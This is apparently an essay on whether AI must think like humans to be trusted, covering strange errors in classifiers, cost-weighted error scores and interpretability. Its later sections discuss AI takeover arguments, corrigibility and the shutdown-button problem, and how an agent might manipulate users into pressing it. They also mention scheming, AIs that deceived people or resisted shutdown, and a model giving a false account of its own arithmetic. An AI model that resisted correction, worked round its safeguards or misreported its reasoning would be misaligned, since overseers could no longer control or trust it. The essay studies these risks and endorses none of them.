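Without that experience, it may be unclear who is to blame when an AI system does harm. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that engineers can't be at fault for failing to foresee a particular strange error if nobody could have. They want compensation schemes that don't depend on finding a culprit. But developers and doctors who know that strange errors occur still have to allow for them, and are to blame if they hide the risk from patients.

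### Counting the cost

We can assign invented harm values to the errors in the two records. Suppose an ordinary error does 1 unit of harm and a severe error does 30. Suppose also that all 50 of the oncologist's errors were ordinary, while two of the AI system's ten were severe.

| | Ordinary errors | Severe errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologist | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| AI system | 8 | 2 | 8 + 60 = 68 |

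The AI system makes a fifth as many errors but does more harm. This is true whenever a severe error does more than 21 times as much harm as an ordinary one.

A reliabilist's easy first reply is to weight errors by the harm they do. The AI system's answer may be better justified but more dangerous to act on, so a user could choose between sources by expected harm instead of success rate.

Computer scientists have a standard way to do this. Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, apply it to image classifiers. For each answer *k* that the system could give, they calculate

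R(*k*) = Σⱼ C(*k*, *j*) × P(*j*)

where P(*j*) is the probability the network assigns to *j* being the right answer, and C(*k*, *j*) is the cost of answering *k* when the truth is *j*. The system then gives the answer with the lowest expected cost. Suppose the lung program puts the probability of cancer at 10%, a missed cancer costs 30 and a needless biopsy costs 1. Answering "harmless" has an expected cost of 0.1 × 30 = 3, and answering "cancer" has one of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The program should report a cancer, although it considers cancer unlikely.

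The method needs reliable probabilities and ratings of how bad each possible mistake is. Strange errors can undermine both. The network that labelled an image a gibbon was 99% confident, which left the ratings little room to change its answer. Karthik and colleagues also prove that if the ratings are based on how far apart two labels are in a tree of categories, the method never changes a first answer to which the network gives a probability above one half. Networks tend to be overconfident, so their first answers often exceed that threshold.

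If people can specify the dangerous errors in advance, they can build a system to correct some of them. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) calls an error "non-human" if it confuses categories whose difference matters, such as benign and malignant. After a network has classified an image, a second model uses the network's probabilities to predict whether its answer is wrong. If so, a third model predicts whether the error is non-human. If the third model predicts that it is, the system switches to the most probable label in the other category. This reduced dangerous errors by 34.1% on images of skin lesions and by 12.6% on images of prostate tissue, so most of them remained.

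Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates admit that people make some of these "non-human" errors too. A doctor who takes a melanoma for a harmless mole makes a very human mistake that may kill someone, while Roger's mistake is bizarre but harmless. An error's severity is therefore a separate problem from its strangeness. To account for severity, we should weight errors by the harm they do, whoever makes them. Strange errors are harder to weight because nobody can estimate the harm from an error that nobody has thought of.

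Severe errors are even harder to measure when they are rare. A system that makes two in 1,000 cases might have a true rate of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per 1,000 (a 95% confidence interval). If its ordinary errors stayed at eight, its weighted score could be as low as 15 or as high as 225. The reliabilist is right to want a weighted score, but a test that measures ordinary errors well may provide almost no information about the severe errors that dominate that score.

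### Durán's reply

Durán defends reliabilism by arguing that a serious error shows that one of computational reliabilism's indicators was inadequate, incorrect or missing.

An inadequate indicator is a good reason for trust only in some conditions. A face-recognition program's record may be a good reason to trust it until people start wearing masks during a pandemic. An incorrect indicator was never a good reason for trust. One example is the accuracy score of the network that was supposed to recognise criminals by their faces. Durán's example of a missing indicator is NarxCare, a program that wrongly flagged a patient, Kathryn, as misusing prescription drugs. Her pets' prescriptions were under her name, and no one had checked whether the program could distinguish them from her own.

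Durán proposes a different remedy for each fault. When conditions change, users should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the program. They should replace an incorrect indicator when they learn of a better one. If an indicator is missing, Durán relies on scientists and other users to debate the program's results and to examine critical ones, such as an accusation of drug misuse. He also allows that an error may be a random fault that says little about the program if it doesn't recur when someone runs the program again under the same conditions. This exception won't cover many strange errors, because a trained classifier will usually give the same wrong answer to the same image.

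Durán's discussion of the Ariane 5 rocket shows that a program doesn't have to be opaque to make a rare, disastrous error. The rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch because its guidance software tried to store a number too large for the space available. The software had worked properly on an earlier rocket, and engineers could have found the fault by formally verifying the code.

Durán's diagnosis is easier to make after an error than before it. Once we know about Kathryn's pets, we can say which check was missing. But a doctor who has to decide today whether to believe a program can't list the checks that nobody has thought of. Durán concedes much of this, saying that missing indicators involve a kind of ignorance and that his conditions will probably not cover every serious error.

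Durán is more convincing when he denies that a single serious error must destroy our trust. An AI system identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. The drug relieved symptoms but could be particularly harmful to patients with weak immune systems. Durán thinks the system remained reliable for other patients. If one serious error always disqualified a source, we would have to stop trusting most experienced doctors.

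### Knowing when a system fails

A critic could reply that we can rule out such mistakes in future only if we know why they happen. In *Machine Guessing, Pigeon Superstition and Trust in AI*, Alvarado (2020) argues that predictive success isn't enough to warrant trust in machine learning, partly because machine learning fails in ways that other methods don't. He compares it to pigeons' ability to recognise patterns, which can be useful without providing the support that science and medicine need. In later work he adds that using a model rigorously requires knowing how and why it fails.

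Rathkopf, one of the two philosophers who defined strange error, has since given a reliabilist answer to this. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf, 2025) argues that scientists need to know the conditions in which errors occur, and enough about the subject to filter out bad results or mark them as doubtful, but don't have to trace an error to its source inside the model.

His main example is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins and other molecules. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape, but the program sometimes predicts a compact one for them. Biologists know that such stretches tend to stay loose and exposed, so its designers made the program favor structures with more exposed parts when it ranks the candidates it has generated. The program also gives each part of the chosen structure a confidence score. When its developers tested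 these scores on proteins outside the training data, low scores did identify the stretches without a fixed shape. The program still predicts shapes that don't exist, but a biologist who knows what a low score means is unlikely to be misled.

This procedure does not make AlphaFold 3 think like a biologist, but it relies on what biologists already knew about proteins. Rathkopf accepts that a reliable procedure of this kind may be impossible where scientists know too little about the subject. That limit matters because people often most want AI's help with subjects they understand poorly.

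### A limit on strangeness

Humphreys proposed to amend reliabilism instead. On his proposal, as Rathkopf and Heinrichs describe it, a model counts as reliable only if none of its errors are too strange. Let *g*(*x*) be the model's output for an input *x*, let *t*(*x*) be the right answer, and let *d* measure how dissimilar people judge two answers to be. The model must then satisfy

*d*(*g*(*x*), *t*(*x*)) ≤ δ for every input *x*

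The relevant scientists would choose the limit, δ. Labelling an elephant as a hippopotamus might fall within it, but labelling a cube as one would not.

Computer scientists already have a rough version of *d*. In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) arrange labels in a tree of categories and measure a mistake's severity by how far up the tree the first category containing both the right and wrong labels is. They found that well-known image classifiers made far fewer mistakes over the years, but that the remaining mistakes were about as severe as before. This still implies progress, because if the proportion of severe mistakes stays the same while the total falls, the number of severe mistakes falls too.

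Rathkopf and Heinrichs find two difficulties with Humphreys's limit. One is that nobody can verify by testing that a program stays within it, because the limit covers every possible input and a test covers only a sample. A program that makes a severe error in 3 of every 1,000 cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 test cases without one. At 30 units each, those errors would total 90 units per 1,000 cases, more than all of the oncologist's errors together. Testers can report only that they haven't yet seen an error beyond the limit, which developers who test their models thoroughly can already report.

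This difficulty seems less serious if we ask for a low rate of strange errors instead of none. We couldn't prove that a human doctor will never make an outrageous mistake, either. Suppose a program makes ten ordinary errors per 1,000 cases. If it handled about 2,250 test cases without a severe error, we could be 95% confident that its total harm is below the oncologist's 50, provided that the test cases are like those it will handle in use.

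The limit could also exclude models that are more accurate than the ones it allows. If a severe error counted as 10 units of harm instead of 30, the AI system's total would be 28, and a rule that rejected it in favour of the oncologist would do harm. There is some evidence of such a trade-off. Bertinetto and colleagues proposed two training methods to make mistakes milder, but both could reduce accuracy. Karthik and colleagues found that these methods had lowered the average severity mostly by adding mild mistakes, while the number of severe ones stayed about the same. In the same way, giving the AI system in the table 40 more ordinary errors would cut its average harm per error from 6.8 to about 2.2 but raise its total harm from 68 to 108.

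Many of the best-known strange errors come from old networks, and newer systems make far fewer obvious mistakes. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, had nine models from 2017 to 2025 describe 200 images, half of them film scenes showing complex social behaviour. One scene showed a boy yelping as a nurse gave him an injection, and a 2017 model mentioned only "a young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man." The recent models' descriptions of such scenes were about as accurate as the best human ones. These models almost never missed or misidentified important objects, or invented ones that weren't there.

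When Murlidaran and Eckstein covered about a third of each image at a time, the parts that most affected the descriptions were still sometimes different for the models and for people. A model can therefore give a human-like answer based on different evidence. A set of 200 images is also too small to reveal errors that happen once in 1,000 cases. As blunders become rarer, they do less harm overall, but testers have fewer chances to learn what they look like.

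### Mistakes that may not be mistakes

Humphreys's limit measures strangeness by human judgements of similarity, which could be a fault when people are the ones missing something. Rathkopf and Heinrichs think we will have to live with strange errors until we have a theory of the *artefacts* of deep learning, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls for. An artefact is a pattern produced by the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn hasn't changed. This Doppler effect can mislead people who don't know about it, but weather forecasters use it to measure how fast something is approaching.

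The features behind a network's apparent mistake could be artefacts of this sort or random noise. Buckner adds that they could also be real patterns that people can't perceive. Many animals see colours that we don't, so plumage that looks dull to us may be striking to other birds.

An experiment from 2019 supports this possibility. Ilyas and colleagues altered images in the way that made a network label the panda a gibbon, kept the resulting wrong labels, and trained a second network only on these images. That network labelled ordinary photographs correctly. The alterations seem to have carried real information about the labels, even though people couldn't see it. Critics replied that the information had leaked from the first network, which had learned from correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but argued that only the features people couldn't see could have carried it. They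 also found that networks trained without such features were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images, which adds to the evidence that making networks less strange can reduce their accuracy.

The lung program marked a spot where the doctor sees nothing. The mark could be a strange error, or the spot could be an early cancer that shows up only in patterns people miss. The doctor can't tell which by looking harder. Biopsies of many such spots would show how often the program is right when radiologists disagree with it. If the program were allowed to mark only what a radiologist would mark, it would avoid these errors but also miss these cancers.

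### Why likeness helps and what could replace it

The oncologist's 1,000 cases are no better at revealing rare errors than the AI system's. We worry less about the oncologist because we also know about other oncologists, and about people in general. If almost none of them has ever made a certain kind of mistake, this one probably won't either. Because the oncologist is similar to them, we can learn a lot from their records about errors too rare to appear in the oncologist's own.

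This supports the evidence claim. If two systems had the same test scores, but we knew that one made the same kinds of errors as people, we would have better grounds for predicting its rare errors, and so for trusting it where those errors matter most. But the helpful similarity is again mainly in behaviour. A system's internal resemblance to us would be useful only if it gave us reason to expect the same errors.

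The argument doesn't support the claim that AI must think like a human to deserve our trust, because there are other ways to learn about rare errors. Every copy of a program is identical, so a manufacturer that collected results from 100 hospitals would have a longer record than any doctor could build in a lifetime. The designers of AlphaFold 3 found where it tends to invent structures and warned its users. If researchers developed the theory of artefacts that Buckner wants, they could anticipate strange errors even in a system entirely unlike us.

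Until then, how much a user loses when an AI doesn't think like a human depends on the task. The lung program gives one of two answers, biopsies can check it, and a doctor who looks at the same scan will catch many of its worst omissions. A new program that chooses among hundreds of diseases has far more ways to be wrong. If it mistakes a brain tumour for meningitis, the diagnosis may sound reasonable to a doctor who doesn't already know the truth, and a 99% success rate would give the doctor no reason to suspect the error.

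## Whether powerful AI agents need human-like motives to be trusted

The lung program only gives an answer, and the doctor decides what to do with it. An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions itself. Suppose the hospital replaces the program with an agent that is told to reduce deaths from lung cancer and that reads scans, books biopsies and writes to patients. Its mistakes can do harm before anyone checks them. If the hospital's checks slow it down, a capable enough agent might find a way round them. The doctor would need to know how often it is right and what it will try to do when it has options that nobody tested.

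We usually answer that second question about people by assuming they want roughly what we would want. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that we can't assume this about AI, and that the difference would be fatal once AI became much more capable than we are.

### The argument from alien drives

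The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has since joined the AI company Anthropic, reconstructs their argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025):

1. Current methods produce AIs with a complex tangle of strange drives, which happened to lead to highly rewarded behaviour in training.
2. What such an AI wants most is a world that people would find basically worthless.
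3. A *superintelligent* AI, one far more capable than any human, could take over the world and get what it wants most.
4. So if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, it will create a world of that kind.

The case for premise 1 starts with how engineers make these systems. They adjust billions of numbers until an AI's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its motives directly, and AIs with many different motives could get the same score. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares pointed out that a taste for sugary and fatty food once led our ancestors to eat healthily. The gap between what people enjoyed and what was good for them was small until technology widened it with foods like Oreos and Doritos.

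Kindness may have an equally accidental history. *Human Values Are Contingent*, one of the book's online supplements, offers a guess about why we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. Early humans needed to predict one another, and they may have done so by using their own brains as a template to imagine being the other person. In the process, they may have felt some of the pain they imagined. An AI doesn't start with a brain like ours, so it has to learn about people as something unlike itself, and it could learn to predict our pain very well without wincing at it.

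Carlsmith isn't sure that premise 1 is true. Evolution could not have made people want to spread their genes as such, because nobody had the concept of a gene. But language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they have concepts such as honesty and harm early in training, and their motives may form around those concepts. He also thinks that if an AI's bizarre behaviour counts as evidence for the premise, its good behaviour in unfamiliar situations should count as evidence against it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human data helps, but only a little. Having a word for kindness is different from being kind, and another supplement, on training with human data, warns that "caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target."

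Carlsmith uses "human-like" here to mean motives built from human concepts, whether or not any human has those motives. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible, and meant by "paperclip" what we mean, would have human-like motives in this sense, but it would still be terrible to put it in charge.

### Why a small difference could matter so much

Premise 2 depends on how hard the AI pursues its goal. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of resources between two things people need, *x* and *y*. The value to people is √(*xy*), which reaches its maximum of 50 when the split is even and falls to zero if either thing is missing. Training has left the AI with a slightly different measure of value, 0.51*x* + 0.49*y*.

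The two measures differ by less than 0.4 for any split between 45–55 and 55–45, so tests in that range would hardly reveal a problem. But an AI that can choose any split will put everything into *x*, which raises its own score from 50 at an even split to 51 and lowers the value to people from 50 to zero.

The supplement *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* argues that the best solution to a problem, by whatever measure, tends to lie at an extreme. Mathematicians have proved a version of this for simple linear problems, and Yudkowsky and Soares think many real problems are similar enough for it to hold. They add that a superintelligence would face extreme options all the time, much as nearly everything in a modern supermarket would have been extreme to our ancestors. Carlsmith accepts the broad worry but thinks nobody has worked out the theory rigorously.

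The argument leaves out that the damage in this example comes from both a slightly wrong goal and nearly unlimited freedom to pursue it. If something limited the AI to splits between 45–55 and 55–45, its faulty measure would leave people only a quarter of a unit worse off.

Human-like motives wouldn't necessarily help, either. The example involves only a measure that is slightly off, not anything alien. People's values differ from one another by at least that much, so the same reasoning should make us afraid of giving any human the same power. Carlsmith made this point in a December 2025 talk, calling the creation of an all-powerful dictator a "dicey game" whether or not the dictator is human. If premise 2 is true, motives have to be exactly right, so human-like ones aren't enough.

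Premise 3 rests on what researchers call *instrumental convergence*. An agent will usually get more of what it wants, whatever that is, if it has power and nobody switches it off. As the supplement *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"* puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The book adds that an AI with many drives will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, so it would always have some use for more power.

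Carlsmith objects that having some use for power is different from trying to seize it. An employee might like to own the company without plotting to steal it, because stealing seems wrong to them or because they would probably get caught. He argues that the book treats taking over the world as having almost no downside for the AI. That might be true for a vastly superior intelligence, but it seems much less likely for the earlier systems, which would be only somewhat better than humans. Lawfare's review likewise lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed among the questions the book leaves open.

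### Refusing harmful options

Carlsmith mainly replies that we shouldn't build the kind of AI the argument applies to. Yudkowsky uses the term *sovereign* for an AI that we could safely leave to optimise the whole future without correcting it. Carlsmith agrees that current methods can't produce one. He instead wants AIs that follow instructions and reject *rogue* options, such as lying to their developers or resisting shutdown. People in the field call an AI that accepts correction *corrigible*.

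Such an AI would use some of its principles to filter its actions. Someone who refuses to lie may refuse today even if this will predictably lead them to tell five lies later, because they aren't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even the number they tell in their lifetime. Similarly, the hospital's agent would reject any action that doesn't follow its instructions. It could still plan years ahead to reduce cancer deaths, but only because someone had told it to.

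Carlsmith thinks an AI's concepts can be stranger without causing harm when it uses them to filter its actions than when it uses them as goals. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in training but differs from it in some odd cases. This AI might still refuse to deceive anyone in the cases that matter, just as two honest people can disagree about white lies and both be trustworthy witnesses. He compares it to a program with a slightly odd concept of a cat, which can still label most new photographs correctly. The oddness would matter much more if we asked the program to produce the *most* cat-like image possible, because it would search for whatever scores highest on its own concept.

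If an AI's motives are alien, there is *some* possible situation in which it will behave in a way we didn't intend. But the argument for doom works only if the AI seeks power catastrophically in a situation it will actually meet, and Carlsmith thinks the book doesn't do enough to show this.

He also argues that we should judge likeness by a system's overall behaviour, not by whether its circuits resemble ours, since people's conduct also comes from a messy mix of mechanisms. In Marr's terms, his question is closer to the task than to the algorithm. Although the debate is about alien minds, his standard covers only behaviour that could be dangerous.

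The comparison with cats is limited, though, because a few mistakes are tolerable in a photograph program. Suppose an agent that could do irreversible harm has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing to do so each time it gets an opportunity. After 10,000 independent opportunities, the chance that it has done so at least once is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Carlsmith grants that such agents must be radically more reliable than image programs. He proposes giving AIs fewer dangerous opportunities and relying on well-behaved copies to help deal with any that misbehave. The second measure works only if the copies don't all fail together.

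### The problem of the shutdown button

In 2014, Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues proposed the idea of AIs that accept correction. Their failure to make it work is one reason Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a forum post that reproduces some of the book's online material, describes the simplest version of the problem.

Let *U*₁ measure how well the AI carries out its normal instructions, and *U*₂ how cleanly it shuts down. We want it to pursue *U*₁ until someone presses a button and *U*₂ from then on. An AI that cares only about *U*₁ will try to stop anyone from pressing the button, since it can do nothing for *U*₁ once it is off. A programmer might therefore give it a combined goal:

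*V* = *U*₁ if nobody has pressed the button, and *U*₂ if somebody has

The AI now has no reason to remove the button, but it does have a reason to influence whether anyone presses it. If shutting down cleanly is easy and scores 10, while the normal task is difficult and scores 7, the AI gains 3 by frightening its user into pressing the button. The programmer could rescale the two measures so that both are worth 10, but if a setback then lowers the expected value of the task to 8, the AI again gains by getting the button pressed. MIRI held workshops on the problem, but none of the mathematicians who came, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, found a really good solution.

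Yudkowsky and Soares argue more broadly that solving hard problems means finding ways around obstacles, and that safeguards are obstacles too. They conclude that training an AI to be more capable works against training it to leave its safeguards alone.

Carlsmith replies that this research focused too much on agents that always maximise one consistent measure. An agent that simply rejects certain actions doesn't fit that description, so the failure to write down a suitable *V* may have little bearing on it. This seems right about the button, but he admits that the broader difficulty remains, in what researchers call the *nearest unblocked neighbour* problem. If the hospital forbids its agent to lie to patients, the agent might mislead them with carefully chosen truths, and someone would then have to forbid that too. The prohibitions also need the right weight. If they are too weak, the agent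 will override them when enough is at stake, and if they are too strong, it may become too cautious about breaking rules to be useful.

These difficulties would arise even with a human-like agent. Carlsmith points out that if the traditional argument is right, even an AI with ideal human morals would find a morally acceptable way to take over. Alien motives make matters worse in a different way, because people will find it harder to predict how the AI will apply its principles to a new case, or to tell whether it is only pretending to have them. Carlsmith expects alien motives to be a likely source of *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well in tests so that it can do something else later.

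For these reasons, he calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human, strangely motivated AIs to turn down opportunities for power. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that this could work, but he would use the first such systems to find a way to avoid relying on it.

### Questions with no answer key

So far, Carlsmith has asked for little similarity between AIs and humans. But in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), he says we may need much more when an AI has to extend a human concept to a situation nobody has faced before.

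His main example is manipulation. Suppose the hospital's agent writes to a patient who is afraid of having a biopsy. It can say that 99 in 100 patients have no serious complication, or that 1 in 100 does. Both are true, but the agent may be able to predict that this patient will agree after reading the first and refuse after the second. It has to choose some wording. Doctors face this problem too, but they can't predict each patient's response nearly as well. At some point, choosing the wording while knowing exactly which decision it will produce starts to look like making the decision for the patient.

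The agent can't always solve this by asking someone, because there may be no time or the case may be too complicated to explain. Even if it can explain, how it phrases the question may determine the answer, which is the problem it was trying to avoid. Steven Byrnes's *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that the same difficulty makes it hard to state a principle that separates good advice from manipulation, because people's goals are partly unsettled and open to influence.

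Reliabilism is little help here because nobody can score the agent's past answers. Even a long-range forecast can eventually be checked against what happened, but no later event will show whether the letter was manipulative. Asking the patient a year later wouldn't settle it, because a very skilful manipulator would leave the patient grateful.

Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more optimistic, partly because philosophy needs no experiments and so could go quickly, and partly because an AI could plausibly copy whatever enables humans to know things about philosophy. The first reason is weaker, because speed doesn't help much if nobody can tell progress from confident error. The second is a reason to make the AI more like us, which Carlsmith also recommends.

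Another reason Carlsmith gives is that there may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept like manipulation. We may simply want the answer we would reach ourselves after enough thought. In that case, an answer is right because suitably careful human reasoning would lead to it, so an AI's likeness to human reasoning is more than evidence that it will get the right answer. This is the best argument for similarity in the debate, but it requires only that the AI reach the conclusions we would endorse, however it gets there. A superintelligence would probably know how people would reason about a case. Carlsmith worries more about whether it would be disposed to follow that reasoning.

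One obvious difficulty is that people disagree. Masley reports in *Ideas from philosophy I use to think about AI* that 52% of professional philosophers accept or lean towards physicalism, roughly the view that everything that exists is physical. Philosophers remain divided even though they have the same kind of brain and centuries of arguments to consider. An AI that reasoned exactly like a philosopher could therefore accept or reject physicalism. Carlsmith gives the example of whether it is wrong to use pigs in medical experiments, a question on which two thoughtful people could start from similar values and still disagree.

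Requiring an AI to reason like a human can rule out answers that hardly anyone would accept, but it doesn't help choose among answers that people dispute. Suppose 100 people consider two letters to patients. If 97 of them say that a letter with an invented statistic is manipulative, an AI that approves of it has gone wrong by almost anyone's standards. If they split 55 to 45 over a letter that tells a frightening but true story, the AI could give either verdict and still be reasoning as people do. Carlsmith recognises this and compares the question "whose version of philosophy?" to the familiar one of whose values an AI should serve. People would have to settle that among themselves even if AI were more human-like.

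Testers could also use the 97 as a partial answer key and score an AI on cases where people largely agree, which would give them a rough track record. But the score would measure the AI's agreement with people on cases that people can judge, and Carlsmith worries about cases that they can't.

He doesn't think every such question is urgent. Nobody needs subtle philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill people or copy itself onto outside computers, and we can live with most philosophical mistakes and correct them later. He would first build AIs that avoid the obvious wrongs, then use them to help with the subtle ones. Manipulation may need attention sooner, because the AIs that help us with this work will already be able to manipulate us.

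### Two attempts to build safety from likeness

If AI must think like a person to be trusted, engineers could try to build it that way. In 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, a start-up in London, proposed *cognitive emulation*, which meant building systems that solve problems through the kinds of steps a person would use, with as little as possible hidden inside a large neural network. Users could then apply what they know about people to judge what a system could do and where it would fail. The leading companies kept to the approach this proposal opposed, training ever more capable general networks, and people now use those networks.

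Much of the appeal of cognitive emulation came from being able to follow and check each step. A procedure that no human would use, such as long division in binary, could offer the same benefit if its steps were clear. The proposal was therefore partly about similarity to human thinking and partly about intelligibility, and a system can have one without the other.

Byrnes wants to copy something more specific. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) concerns a hypothetical future AI that learns in roughly the way the human brain does. Such an AI would have a *reward function*, a piece of code that determines which outcomes its learning reinforces. Byrnes thinks people have something similar in their innate drives, and that two of these drives explain much of our decency:

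- *Sympathy Reward* makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering.
- *Approval Reward* makes it pleasant to think that people we admire think well of us. Over time this becomes pride in being a certain sort of person, for example an honest one.

Byrnes thinks an AI would need both Sympathy Reward and pride in respecting people's wishes. With Sympathy Reward alone, it might decide that the best way to make people happy is to strap them to tables and give them heroin. The pride is meant to prevent this. He would leave out the corresponding drives towards enemies, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and pick fights.

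Byrnes describes several ways this could go wrong. An AI with human-like sympathy might not extend it to humans, just as most people feel nothing for bacteria. Or it might extend it too far and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. The hardest problem he raises is that human-like motives may not restrain a powerful AI. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, but an AI clever enough never to get caught would have no such thought to hold it back. And if it wanted admiration, it could get more by altering people's brains than by deserving it.

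Byrnes also gives reasons to think human decency could survive great power. People care how they would look even to someone who can't catch them, such as Jesus or a cartoon character, and even a powerful agent couldn't brainwash a fictional character. He also cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. One politician is little evidence, particularly since, as Byrnes notes, Lee's power was never absolute. No human has ever been as much more powerful than everyone else as an AI agent might be, so we have no examples of human decency under those conditions.

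### Ambition and deceit

Human motives also include some that nobody would want in a powerful machine. Ambitious people deceive their rivals, and people with power often misuse it. Byrnes can leave the worst drives out of his design because he chooses each drive individually. The motives a language model learns from human writing aren't selected as carefully, since that writing is full of liars and tyrants too.

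Human-like motives may already be causing trouble. In his talk, Carlsmith mentioned experiments in which researchers trained a model to write bad computer code and it began to behave badly in other ways. One interpretation is that the model had inferred what sort of person would write such code. He also said in late 2025 that he had not yet seen an AI scheming in pursuit of strange goals of its own. AIs that had deceived people or resisted shutdown had mostly done so for reasons people can easily understand, such as finishing a task, protecting a value they had learned or surviving. On that evidence, the misconduct seen so far looks more human than alien. Future misconduct may be different, and he said he would change his mind if it was.

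Carlsmith most wants an AI to let its developers retrain it or switch it off. People resist attempts to change their values or end their lives, so an AI that was more like us in this respect would be harder to trust. He suggests that an AI could be like a conscientious objector, refusing to take part in something immoral, but without resisting retraining or shutdown afterwards. He is uneasy about asking this of a mind that might be like ours, and suspects that it may be unnatural for any advanced intelligence.

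Familiar vices have the advantage that we know how to guard against them. Hospitals have one person order drugs and another pay for them, because they know how people steal. But such precautions assume that the thief is no cleverer than the auditors. It would be more useful to know whether the hospital's agent rejects harmful options because it is disposed to or because it expects someone would notice if it chose them. A human-like agent and an alien one could both behave perfectly for either reason, so the doctor may not be able to tell which it is from their behaviour.

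## The interpretability answer: understanding a mechanism can replace sharing it

When we can't tell from a system's behaviour why it acts as it does, interpretability researchers may be able to find out by analysing the trained network to work out the steps it follows. If someone understands those steps and can see that they are sound, it may not matter that no person would follow them. This would be a way to gain intrinsic trust, which requires a system's reasoning to meet our standards but not to resemble ours.

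### An unfamiliar way to add

One of the clearest successes concerns clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after nine is two. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so that 100 + 50 makes 37. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and learned to add nearly all the others correctly. The training didn't specify a method, and Nanda and colleagues set out to discover the one the network had learned.

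A person would add 100 and 50 and then subtract 113. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles with identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

It does this at five frequencies, with *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113 and *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It then gives each possible answer *c* a score, and chooses the answer with the highest:

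score(*c*) = Σₖ cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*))

For 100 + 50, the answer 37 leaves *a* + *b* − *c* = 113. Every angle is then a whole number of turns, so all five cosines are 1 and the score is 5. For the answer 38, the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to about −2. With only one frequency, a wrong answer could score almost as high as the right one. For the answer 45, the cosine is 0.998 at *k* = 14, but it is −0.99 at *k* = 35, and the total over all five frequencies is only 1.4. (The real network weights the five frequencies slightly differently.) Because 113 is prime, a wrong answer's cosine is below 1 at every one of these frequencies, so the right answer always has the highest score.

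A network can contain sines and cosines without using them, so Nanda and colleagues ran *ablation* tests, which remove part of a computation to see how the output changes. Removing any of the five frequencies from the final scores made the network perform much worse. Removing everything except those five cut a standard measure of error by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in one layer with simple formulas that their account predicted, and accuracy stayed the same.

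Probably no person has ever added two numbers this way, but we can see exactly why the method works. Like binary arithmetic, it is a counterexample to the claim that AI must think as we do, but only for a task with an agreed procedure. We also don't need the explanation to trust the method in this case, since a computer could check all 12,769 pairs in a moment. The example matters because it shows that people can fully understand a mechanism they don't share.

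Similar methods turn up in larger models. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a spiral and seem to add them by rotation. But an explanation of one network may not hold for another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings produced quite different methods for the same sums.

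A method can also look alien because of the tools researchers use to study it. Networks that multiply on a clock seemed to use a much messier method than networks that add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this impression to a mathematical tool suited to addition. Using a tool suited to multiplication, researchers could see that the network turns multiplication into addition, much as people once did with tables of logarithms.

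### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 when it answers without writing out any steps. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a number near 92. The other handles only the last digits, using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 makes a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

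When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. They traced the answer in this conversation too, and found the same two paths.

They explain the mismatch by how the model learned. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but it had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic in its head. It would probably have described the schoolbook method whichever method it used:

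P(schoolbook explanation | schoolbook method) ≈ P(schoolbook explanation | another method)

A human-like explanation gives us no reason to think that a human-like process produced the answer, because the explanation is equally likely whether or not such a process produced the answer.

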